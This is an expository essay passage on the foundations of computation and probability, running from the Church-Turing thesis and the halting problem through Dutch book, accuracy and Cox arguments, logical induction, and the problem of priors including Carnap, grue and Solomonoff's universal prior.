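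Still, the early definitions were not fully independent. Gödel, Church and Kleene discussed these questions with one another. Turing learned of Church's proposal only when his own paper was nearly ready, so his agreement with them counts for more. Kreisel raised a deeper objection by asking what rules out a systematic error. The definitions could all agree and still be wrong if they left out the same kind of calculation.

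Logicians had already come close to accepting a definition that was too narrow. The primitive recursive functions are those one can build from very simple ones by repeating operations a number of times fixed in advance. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) recall in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* that for some time people took these to be all the calculable functions. Then in 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone can calculate by rule but that is not primitive recursive.

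Gödel was therefore not convinced in 1934 that even his own, wider notion of recursion covered every effective calculation. Church reported in a letter of November 1935 that Gödel found the lambda calculus "thoroughly unsatisfactory" as a definition. Gödel suggested stating axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculation and working from those.

Church did have a direct argument. An algorithm proceeds by steps, and if each step is recursive, so is the whole. But he gave only examples to support the claim that each step must be recursive, and that claim raises much the same question as the original one. The logician Wilfried Sieg has called this the argument's stumbling block.

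### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

Turing started instead by asking what limits any person must work within when calculating. In 1936 a "computer" was a human being, usually a clerk, who did calculations.

The clerk writes symbols on paper, which we can treat as a long strip of squares. There can be only finitely many kinds of symbol, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once. For example, nobody can tell whether two rows of about fifteen nines are the same length without comparing them digit by digit. In each elementary step, the clerk changes at most one symbol and shifts attention by at most a fixed distance.

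The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and on what Turing called the clerk's "state of mind". Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, again because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the clerk would confuse them. A clerk who needs to keep track of more can write more down.

Given these limits, one can build a machine to do the clerk's work. It has one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind, scans as many squares as the clerk can see at once, and follows a table of what the clerk would do in each case. An ordinary Turing machine, which scans one square at a time, can do the same work in more, smaller steps.

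States of mind are the most suspicious part of Turing's argument, and he gave a second version without them. In this version, the clerk stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to carry on. The note replaces the state of mind, and it is only a finite string of symbols.

Turing's argument starts with things people can check against their own experience of arithmetic, and its steps are too simple to hide any ingenuity. It does not depend on comparing one formal system with another. Gödel accepted it and later called Turing's definition correct "beyond any doubt". Church wrote in a review that Turing's version made the connection with the ordinary notion of computation immediately clear.

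Some doubts remained about the details. Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, thought that Turing had moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a strip. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit. That seems a better objection to the idea that minds are machines than to Turing's definition, which concerns people following fixed rules.

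### The halting problem

A definition of mechanical computation makes it possible to prove that no mechanical procedure can do certain tasks. The best-known is deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. This can be very hard to tell. A program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false.

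Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof, which goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program H that always gives the right answer. Given any program p and any input x, it outputs "yes" if p eventually stops on x and "no" if p runs for ever.
2. A program is a piece of text, so one program can be the input to another, or to itself.
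3. Use H to write a new program D. Given a program p, D first runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is p itself. If the answer is "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "no", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, then H must have output "no", which means that D does not stop. If D runs for ever, then H must have output "yes", which means that D does stop.

Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. The argument is diagonal, like Russell's, because the contradiction arises when a program is given its own code as input. It shows that no single program can find the answer for all programs, though people can often find it for particular ones.

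Turing proved that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine will go on printing digits forever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu show that the second problem is equivalent to the halting problem. Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, though his paper doesn't use the word "halt" and he designed his machines to run forever. Hamkins and Nenu find the familiar proof in a 1952 book by Kleene and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis, but they still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

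Turing then returned to Hilbert's question. For each machine, he constructed a formula of first-order logic that has a proof exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A machine that could decide which formulas have proofs could therefore decide which machines ever print a 0, and no machine can do that. Church had reached the same conclusion by another route a few months earlier, in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Hilbert and Ackermann had written in their 1928 textbook that they expected a systematic treatment of logical formulas to be possible, but they removed that sentence from the next edition.

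### Gödel on independence from the formalism

A diagonal argument shows that the primitive recursive functions don't include every function a clerk can calculate by rule. We can list the primitive recursive functions as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. A clerk can calculate g, but g differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not on the list. Why doesn't the same argument work against Turing's definition?

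Turing found the mistake in this argument. Some machines on the list never produce an answer, so the clerk would wait forever for them. To leave them out, the clerk would need a mechanical way to identify them, and there isn't one. Because this problem is undecidable, the definition does not defeat itself.

Gödel thought this remarkable. He said in 1946 that Turing's work had given the first "absolute" definition of an interesting epistemological notion, one "not depending on the formalism chosen". Moving to a stronger formal system does not make any new functions computable. Provability, by contrast, depends on the system, because by the incompleteness theorems any suitable consistent system fails to prove some sentence that a stronger system proves. Tarski's definition of truth, too, applies to only one language at a time.

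This independence has limits. Turing defined a computable number as one whose digits a machine can write out, and Hamkins and Nenu explain why this definition makes even addition difficult. Suppose one machine has so far printed 0.222… and another 0.777…. The sum may begin with 0.999… or 1.000…, depending on digits not yet printed, and no general method can determine when it is safe to print the first digit. Mathematicians now avoid this problem by representing a computable number as a sequence of ever closer fractions. Both definitions cover the same numbers, so agreement on which numbers are computable did not settle how best to represent them.

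### Why the thesis is not a theorem

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person can calculate by an effective method. Church first presented it as a definition. Post objected that it was a hypothesis about human limits, and that calling it a definition hid the need to keep testing it.

Kleene argued that nobody could prove the thesis because one of the two concepts it connects is vague. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because the converse involves the same vague concept and is easy to prove. A person can calculate whatever a Turing machine computes by following the machine's table. Proving the thesis itself is harder because it requires a premise about everything people could do by following rules. Turing thought all arguments for the thesis were ultimately appeals to intuition, and he later described a closely related claim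 as "something between a theorem and a definition".

Several logicians have since tried to state the necessary premises as axioms, as Gödel had suggested. Turing's human clerk changes one symbol at a time, but a machine may change many at once, so Gandy gave axioms for machines in 1980. His axioms reflect a minimum size for a machine's parts and a maximum speed for signals between them, and he proved that Turing machines can calculate whatever machines satisfying these axioms can. Sieg gave axioms for Turing's clerk.

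Dershowitz and Gurevich aimed to assume less about what a calculation looks like. They had noticed that Turing took for granted that a clerk can code every structure used in a calculation as a string of symbols. Put informally, their four postulates are:

- An algorithm determines a sequence of states.
- Each state is a mathematical structure, and it makes no difference which particular objects make up the structure.
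- A fixed, finite description governs every step from one state to the next.
- At the start, only operations that are undeniably computable are available.

The first three axioms cover all step-by-step algorithms, including those that work with infinitely precise real numbers. The fourth rules out uncomputable operations at the start. From these they proved that every function on the natural numbers that an algorithm satisfying all four computes is recursive. Gurevich suggests in *Unconstrained Church-Turing thesis cannot possibly be true* (2019) that the proof came so late because logicians had studied only effective algorithms, although it was easier to find axioms for all algorithms first and then add a restriction.

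As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument for the thesis convinces only those who accept that the axioms give a satisfactory account of effective calculation, which is another unproved thesis of much the same kind. The work was still worth doing because, like Kreisel's argument about validity, it replaces one large bridging premise with several smaller ones, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can now be asked which premise is false.

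### What physical systems can compute

One critic argued that the postulates are false of the real world because they leave out probabilistic and quantum computation. In *Basic interactive algorithms* (2025), Gurevich replies that the critic confuses two theses. Church and Turing were concerned with deterministic calculation by people, and whether any physical device could do more is a separate question.

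Turing's argument does not settle whether a machine could compute more than a person can, because its premises are about human eyes, memory and paper. Suppose a machine performed its first step in one minute and each later step in half the time of the one before. It would complete infinitely many steps within two minutes, and it could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. It would write "no", then imitate the program, and change the answer to "yes" if the program stopped. After two minutes the answer would be correct. Probably nobody can build such a machine, but the obstacle is physical rather than logical.

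Some physicists and logicians have described less fanciful devices that would exploit the way gravity slows time in general relativity. No one has settled whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy.

The original thesis also does not concern speed. A method counts as effective even if it would take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists often add the assumption that an ordinary computer can simulate any other device without being enormously slower. Quantum computers may well violate that assumption, and they could do so without computing any function that Turing's clerk could not compute with enough paper.

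## Why should degrees of belief obey the laws of probability?

A proof makes its conclusion as certain as its premises. Most beliefs are less secure than that, and the mathematics for handling them began with gambling. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about the problem of points, which asks how two players should divide the stakes if they have to stop early. In Pascal's example, each player stakes 32 pistoles (gold coins), and the first to win three rounds takes everything. Each player has an even chance of winning each round, and they stop when the score is 2–1.

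Luca Pacioli had proposed in 1494 dividing the money in proportion to the rounds already won, which would give the leader two thirds. Pascal and Fermat looked instead at what could still happen. Two more rounds would certainly settle the game. The leader wins the game in three of the four equally likely outcomes, so Fermat's method gives him three quarters of the 64 pistoles, or 48. Pascal reasoned backwards from the next round. If the leader wins it, he takes 64, and if he loses, the players are level and take 32 each. He therefore has 32 for certain and an even chance of another 32, which again makes 48.

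These numbers describe a fair game. The claim that such numbers should also describe a person's confidence goes a step further. The philosopher Alan Hájek, who came to the subject from mathematics and statistics, recalls in *Masses of formal philosophy* that he enjoyed the theorems but wondered what the "P" in them meant. Philosophers had been asking that question since about 1650.

### The axioms and Bayes's rule

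In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms that mathematicians still use. Applied to propositions, they are:

1. P(A) is never negative.
2. P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Kolmogorov also extended the third axiom to infinite lists of alternatives. Philosophers call credences *coherent* if they satisfy the axioms.

The probability of H given E is P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not zero. By the same definition, P(H and E) also equals P(E | H) × P(H), so

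P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

This is Bayes's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* applies it to a university where 35% of students take a philosophy class, 20% of all students have high grades, and 25% of those who take philosophy have high grades. The probability that a student with high grades takes philosophy is 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.20, or about 44%. Out of 400 students, 80 have high grades, and 35 of those 80 take philosophy.

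Bayes's *rule*, or conditionalization, is a claim about how people should change their minds. Someone who learns E and nothing else should adopt P(H | E) as the new credence in H. The theorem follows from a definition, but the rule needs a defence of its own, as do the axioms when they are applied to belief. (The 35% came from the registrar, and the axioms don't settle what to start from when there are no records.)

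### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one side is bound to lose overall. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in a 1926 essay, and de Finetti developed it in 1937. If a person's credence in A is 0.6, then 60 cents seems a fair price for her to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise.

Suppose she has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. She will pay $1.20 for the two tickets, and exactly one of them will pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. If her credences are 0.4 and 0.4, a bookie buys both tickets from her for 80 cents and collects $1. If she has credence 0.9 in a tautology, she will accept 90 cents for a ticket that has to pay $1. The general case of the third axiom works the same way. When A and B are incompatible, a ticket on "A or B" pays exactly what separate tickets on A and B pay together. If she prices these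 differently, the bookie sells her the more expensive version and buys the cheaper one from her.

The Dutch book argument would give no reason to have coherent credences if people who had them could also be made to lose money in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman with proving in 1955 that they can't, as long as the number of bets is finite. If a person's credences are coherent, each bet at that person's own prices has an average gain of zero, weighted by those credences. Any finite set of these bets therefore also has an average gain of zero, so it can't lose money in every case, because its average would then be negative.

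But a person can refuse to bet, or never meet a bookie. A friendly bookie might also buy both tickets from the person with credences of 0.6, paying her $1.20 when she will owe only $1. Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and asks why a possible sure gain isn't as strong a reason for incoherence as a possible sure loss is against it. He answers that people should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent person would then buy both tickets for a total of 90 cents, so she can make sure gains too, but only an incoherent person is open to sure losses.

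One remaining objection is that betting is not believing. Ramsey and de Finetti took the underlying fault to be a kind of inconsistency, which is there even if nobody places a bet. The person with two credences of 0.6 values the same thing in two ways, because she would pay $1.20 for the tickets separately, although she can see that together they are worth exactly $1. The argument still assumes that credences commit people to prices, and that the fair price of a package is the sum of the fair prices of its parts. Anyone who doubts the third axiom may well doubt the second assumption too, since it is also a claim about adding.

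### The accuracy argument

James Joyce argued in 1998 that incoherent credences are bad in a way that has nothing to do with money, because they are further from the truth than they need to be. The mathematics goes back to de Finetti. Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and penalize each credence by the square of its distance from the right number. This is the Brier score. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A earn a penalty of

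(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52,

and the total is the same whichever proposition is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 earn 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. They are more accurate in every possible case, or in the jargon, they *dominate* the others.

A graph shows why this happens, with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other. The truth is at either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between these two corners. The penalty is the squared distance from a person's credences to the true corner. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to both corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the penalty by the squared length of the move, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

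Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the result for any finite list of propositions. They showed that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set gets a lower penalty in every case, and that no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every case. Their theorem also covers many other penalties, provided they are continuous and *proper*. A penalty is proper if a person with credence p in a proposition expects to do best by reporting p. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later weakened the continuity condition as far as possible.

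The choice of penalty matters a great deal. Suppose we use the plain distance from the truth instead of its square. Then credences of 0.6 and 0.6 get a total penalty of 1, and so do 0.5 and 0.5, so the incoherent person does no worse than the coherent one. In an election that one of three candidates must win, credences of one third in each get a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while credences of zero in all three get only 1. This measure therefore favours an incoherent person who is certain that every candidate will lose.

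Plain distance is not proper. Predd and colleagues point out that someone with credence 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 from reporting it honestly and 0.47 from reporting 0.65. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports Joyce's argument that a measure of accuracy should be proper. He argues that for any coherent credences, there is some evidence to which they are the only rational response. They could not be if they led a person to expect other credences to be at least as accurate. Hájek has criticized this argument. It does favor coherent credences from the start, since it assumes that each of them is sometimes rational, although it doesn't assume that incoherent ones are always irrational.

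Another objection is that accuracy may conflict with evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that dominates hers on the Brier score changes the 0.7, the one credence her evidence supported. But she could instead keep the 0.7 and lower the 0.6 to 0.3. The new pair does not dominate her present credences, because it does worse if the coin lands tails, but its average penalty given the known chance is 0.42, compared with 0.51 for her present credences. Richard Pettigrew has generalized this reply by comparing credences by their average penalties under each of the possible chances.

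The bridging premise of the dominance argument is that people should not keep their credences when other credences are sure to be more accurate by a proper measure. The argument only makes sense when having a belief doesn't change whether it is true, so the premise needs one exception. Suppose a mind-reader will make A true if your credences are exactly 0.8 in A and 0.1 in not-A, and will otherwise arrange the facts to make you inaccurate. Those incoherent credences are then the most accurate you can have.

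### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the laws of probability without bets or penalties. Write Bel(V | U) for the strength of a person's belief in V given U. Cox took this to be a real number and made two main assumptions:

- Bel(not V | U) depends only on Bel(V | U).
- Bel(V and W | U) depends only on Bel(V | U) and Bel(W | V and U).

Both assumptions are plausible. To judge how likely a horse is to start a race and win it, one can judge how likely it is to start, and then how likely it is to win if it starts. Cox concluded that anyone who reasons like this has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, perhaps after a change of scale, like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. One enthusiast called this the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory".

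The main step concerns the function F that combines the two numbers in the second assumption. A person can build up a belief in three claims together by joining the first two and then adding the third, or by joining the last two first. The results must agree, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

If a sufficiently smooth F satisfies this equation for all numbers, it must be multiplication once the numbers are suitably rescaled. But the reasoning about three claims establishes the equation only for numbers that occur together among a person's beliefs, and if those beliefs concern finitely many propositions, only finitely many combinations of numbers occur.

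*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2011, first published in 1999), exploits this gap. His example has twelve possible outcomes and beliefs that differ from ordinary probabilities by a tiny amount δ in a few places. Combining 5/11 with 11/19 gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with 5/11 gives 3/11. The equation would therefore require that combining 3/5 with 5/19 give the same result as combining 3/11 with 11/19. In the example, the first gives (3 − δ)/19 and the second gives 3/19. The two results can differ because the numbers belong to beliefs about different outcomes. Cox's two assumptions hold and F meets any smoothness requirement, but no change of scale turns the beliefs into probabilities.

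Stronger assumptions can repair the theorem. Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 by assuming, in effect, that a person's beliefs come arbitrarily close to every combination of three values, which requires infinitely many propositions. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, conceded that Cox had explicitly assumed the equation for all numbers in 1946, but thought this made the theorem no more persuasive. Cox also needed a much less natural equation for negation, which hardly anyone had mentioned. Another repair is to suppose that people could always add irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, to supply the missing values, but they would then need beliefs about events they never cared about. The bridging premise is therefore that belief is a single number that follows the same smooth rules everywhere, including at values that no actual belief takes. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian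 Interpretation of Probability* (2015) reported that no single proof yet covered both a pair of dice and the infinite spaces of functions that some statisticians use.

### What three arguments add to one

Rejecting all three arguments requires more than one objection, unless they share a mistake. Someone who thinks bets have nothing to do with belief may still care about accuracy, and someone who doubts that accuracy has a correct measure may still find Cox's assumptions natural. Kreisel worried that the equivalent definitions of computation might share a mistake, and the three arguments here have some obvious shared assumptions to examine.

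Each argument represents a belief by one exact number. A person who is somewhere between 50% and 70% sure that she switched off the gas, and can't say more, has not made any of the errors described above. Some philosophers represent her belief by a set of credences. The usual versions of the arguments also rely on classical logic, in which exactly one of A and not-A is true. Robbie Williams has worked out how the accuracy argument changes when a proposition can be neither true nor false. If the ideal credence in such a proposition is zero, the picture has a third corner at (0, 0), and credences of 0.3 in A and 0.3 in not-A can no longer be beaten, though credences of 0.6 in each still can.

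Even someone who accepts every premise learns only how beliefs should fit together. Credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation are coherent, and so are 0.99 and 0.01. Savage's later derivation of probabilities from preferences also permits either pair.

### Logical omniscience

The arguments also assume that a person can tell which cases are possible. The second axiom requires credence 1 in every tautology, and stronger versions require it in every logical truth. Church and Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. The requirement that a rational person know all the logical truths anyway is called logical omniscience.

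*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from elementary arithmetic, so coherence requires a person to be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. But if she hasn't calculated the digit, it would be more sensible for her to give the claim a probability of 10%. A bookie who has looked up the digit could then take her money, but that shows only that the bookie knows more. Mathematicians can also gather strong evidence for a conjecture long before anyone proves it, but a perfectly coherent reasoner would never need such evidence.

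Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the constraints should apply only to what a person has worked out so far, and Pettigrew applied this idea to the accuracy argument in 2021. If we count as possible every case that she has not yet ruled out, the picture for the digit of π has both its corners again, and nothing dominates credences of 0.1 and 0.9. But nothing dominates 0.99 and 0.01 either, and a theory of logical uncertainty should explain why those credences would be foolish.

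### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues address the problem by weakening the Dutch book. They imagine a slow process that adds theorems to a list day by day, such as a community of mathematicians submitting checked proofs. A reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and anyone may buy or sell at that price a share worth $1 if the sentence is true. A trader is a strategy for dealing at these prices. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to compute its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

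A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. Each day, the possible values are those consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems listed so far. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. It would risk a limited amount until the theorem was listed, then gain 50 cents every day. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

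It is not obvious that such prices exist. A sentence might mean "my price today is below 50 cents". It is then true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A continuous trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one, gives each a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

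Many good properties follow from this single condition. The price of each sentence settles down, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The final prices obey the laws of probability. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, for instance, a trader could gain 10 cents a day by buying it. Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but runs for much longer on each new input, then for large enough n, the claim that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2 is priced close to $1 by day n, even if running the program would take vastly longer. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n, a value that coherence alone does not determine.

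None of this determines what anyone should believe today, because a logical inductor would still be one if we replaced its prices for the first million days with nonsense. There is also no general way to compute how long a theorem's price will take to get close to 1, since that would let us decide which sentences are theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that someone who has seen every instance of a true generalization should become certain of it. The algorithm doesn't meet this condition, and no computable method can meet it while also being coherent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues the work on the limits of computable methods.

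Later writers have valued the idea more for its framework than for its algorithm. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, while *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that it gives no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from belief to choice. Its agent faces a series of decisions, including bets on digits of π and games against other agents. The agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

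*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies logical induction to programs that can read each other's code. If a program cooperates only after proving that its partner will cooperate, an unfinished search for a proof is of no use to it. With logical induction, the program could assign a probability to its partner cooperating and revise it as the search continues.

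## Can probability theory say what to believe before the evidence?

In the example of the disease that affects one person in a thousand, a positive test meant about a 9% chance of illness. If the disease affected half the population, the same result would mean a 99% chance. Doctors can look up how common a disease is, but there are no records of how often theories of gravity turn out to be true. A prior is the set of credences a person holds before taking in some evidence, and the problem of the priors is the question of where those credences should come from. The axioms hardly help, since they allow any credence from 0 to 1 in a hypothesis that is neither a tautology nor a contradiction.

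A person's starting assumptions can determine whether evidence counts for or against a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the statistician I. J. Good, published in 1967. One possible world contains 100 ravens, all black, and a million other things. Another contains 1,000 ravens, all but one of them black, and a million other things. Suppose someone thinks the two worlds equally likely, picks an object at random and finds a black raven. Picking a black raven is about ten times as likely in the second world, where ravens are more common, so her credence that all ravens are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

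Subjectivists, such as de Finetti, think any coherent prior is a reasonable place to start. Objectivists think the axioms are incomplete and look for a further principle that picks out the right prior.

### The principle of indifference

The oldest proposed rule for setting probabilities before the evidence is the principle of indifference. Under this principle, if exactly one of n possibilities is true and the evidence favours none of them, each has probability 1/n. In a race between three unknown horses, Athena, Beatrice and Cecil, this gives Athena a 1/3 chance of winning. But if the possibilities are that Athena wins or that she loses, and the evidence favours neither, the same principle gives her a 1/2 chance.

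Many quantities have no finest division, so we can't always choose the finest one, even if the finer division into horses seems natural. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a version of a paradox that Joseph Bertrand had published a century earlier. A factory cuts iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less?

- The edge lies between 0 and 2 cm, and half of that range is at or below 1 cm. The answer is 1/2.
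- The area of a face lies between 0 and 4 square cm, and a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face of 1 square cm. The answer is 1/4.
- The volume lies between 0 and 8 cubic cm, and the same cube has a volume of 1 cubic cm. The answer is 1/8.

These are three different probabilities for a single event.

For quantities like these, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed giving equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. If the edges run from 0.5 to 2 cm, then the ranges from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 2 each get probability 1/2. The corresponding volumes run from 1/8 to 1 and from 1 to 8 cubic centimetres. Both ranges span a factor of eight, so they also get 1/2 each. The rule works for this factory but not for van Fraassen's, whose cubes can be as small as you like. Their edge lengths can be divided into infinitely many ranges that each span a factor of two, and if all of these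 had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1.

Some objectivists accept that the answer depends on the description, because people's choice of description reflects what they already know. For example, a foreman who sets the machine by length has some reason to think in lengths. Pettigrew has extended the accuracy argument to indifference by showing that people who depart from it run a greater risk of being far from the truth. But his argument starts from a list of possibilities, and the possibilities in the cube factory can be listed by length, area or volume.

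### Carnap's inductive logic

Carnap hoped that logic could supply the list. People can use deductive logic to check whether evidence guarantees a conclusion. In *Logical Foundations of Probability*, he tried to define a number for how strongly evidence supports a conclusion that it doesn't guarantee. This number was meant to depend only on the meanings of the sentences stating the evidence and the conclusion, so that anyone could calculate it as they might check a proof.

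Such a logic would help with David Hume's problem of induction, which is to justify expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Suppose a coin has landed tails nine times in a row, and we want the probability of a tenth tail. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, two begin with nine tails, and one of those ends with a tail. If all the sequences are equally likely, the probability is therefore 1/2. It would be 1/2 after a run of any length, so on this prior nobody can learn from a run of tails.

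Carnap instead gave equal probability to each possible *number* of tails, from 0 to 10, and then divided it equally among the sequences with that number. Ten tails can occur in only one way, so that sequence gets 1/11. There are ten sequences with nine tails and one head, and each gets 1/110. The probability of a tenth tail, given nine, is therefore

(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/110) = 10/11.

This is much closer to how people reason about an unfamiliar coin. But the axioms permit both priors, as well as perverse ones on which every tail makes the next tail less likely.

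In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) Carnap showed that these two priors belong to a larger family. Suppose each observation is of one of k types, and that s of the first n observations were of a certain type. The probability that the next one is of that type is

(s + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how slowly a person learns. It works like a stock of λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the types, which the person adds to the real ones. For nine tails in nine tosses:

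| λ | Probability of a tenth tail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 20 | 66% |
| infinite | 50% |

A few plausible assumptions determine the formula, except for the value of λ. They are that the order of the observations makes no difference, that the types start out equally probable, and that the probability of a type depends only on how often it has occurred and on the total number of observations. The result also requires at least three types and a few technical conditions. W. E. Johnson, a Cambridge logician, had already found it, and it appeared in print in 1932. Carnap could say that a low λ would predict best in a uniform world and a high λ in a disorderly one. But to know which kind of world this is, one would already have to have solved Hume's problem.

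Scientific laws were another problem, because no finite run of tails would give a positive probability to the law that the coin *always* lands tails. With λ = 2, the probability of m more tails after the first nine is 10/(10 + m), which is 10% for 90 more tails and approaches zero as m grows. Carnap replied that an engineer who relies on a law needs it to hold only for the next bridge. In 1966 the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka gave laws a positive probability, but his method needed a second free parameter.

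### Grue

Nelson Goodman raised a deeper difficulty in the 1940s, and his best-known version of it is in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Suppose all nine emeralds examined so far have been green. With λ = 2 and two types, green and not green, Carnap's formula gives a probability of 10/11 that the next emerald is green. But all nine have also been grue, so the formula gives 10/11 for grue as well. If nobody examines the next emerald until 2100, it cannot be both green and grue, yet the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

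Carnap wanted to restrict his logic to purely qualitative terms, which would exclude "grue" as an artificial word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that which words need a date in their definitions depends on which language one starts with. Let *bleen* mean blue if first examined before 2100 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if first examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise". Both languages have the same logic. Goodman's solution was to trust words that people have often used in successful predictions. This may be sound advice, but it relies on the history of a language, and Carnap wanted the probabilities to come from logic alone.

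As in the cube factory, the problem is that the answer depends on how we describe the possibilities. Carnap worked on the subject until his death in 1970. His last system had additional parameters, such as how similar two colours are, and he had come to accept that reasonable people might choose different values for them. By then his inductive logic had moved much closer to the subjectivists' view.

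### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff, who had taken classes with Carnap in Chicago, replaced the choice of a language with the choice of a computer. In papers published in 1964, he imagined tossing a coin to choose each binary digit of a program, then feeding the program to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The prior probability of some data is the probability that the machine's output begins with those data. A particular 10-digit program has a probability of 1/1,024, and a particular 20-digit program has a probability of about one in a million, so data that a short program can produce get a high prior. This makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

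If the data come from any process whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the errors in predictions from Solomonoff's prior must eventually become very small. This is because the expected total of the squared errors is finite, even over an endless sequence. However, no computer can calculate the prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will ever print the data, which is a form of the halting problem.

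The prior also depends on the machine. Gödel admired Turing's definition because the same functions are computable whichever formalism is chosen, but the length of the programs varies with that choice. If one machine needs a 100-bit interpreter to imitate another, its prior for any data is at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the other's. That factor stays the same however much data arrive, so enough data will eventually outweigh it. But 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, and a human lifetime may not contain enough evidence to do so. One could also design a machine on which the shortest program for the colours of emeralds makes them grue.

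Luke Muehlhauser used Solomonoff's theory as a warning in 2013, when he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, he wrote that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". Some very sophisticated thinkers had claimed that Solomonoff had solved the problem of induction. Muehlhauser thought they were wrong, for "relatively subtle reasons" that he did not spell out. The mathematics leaves open at least the choice of machine, which is easy to miss because the prior is called "universal".

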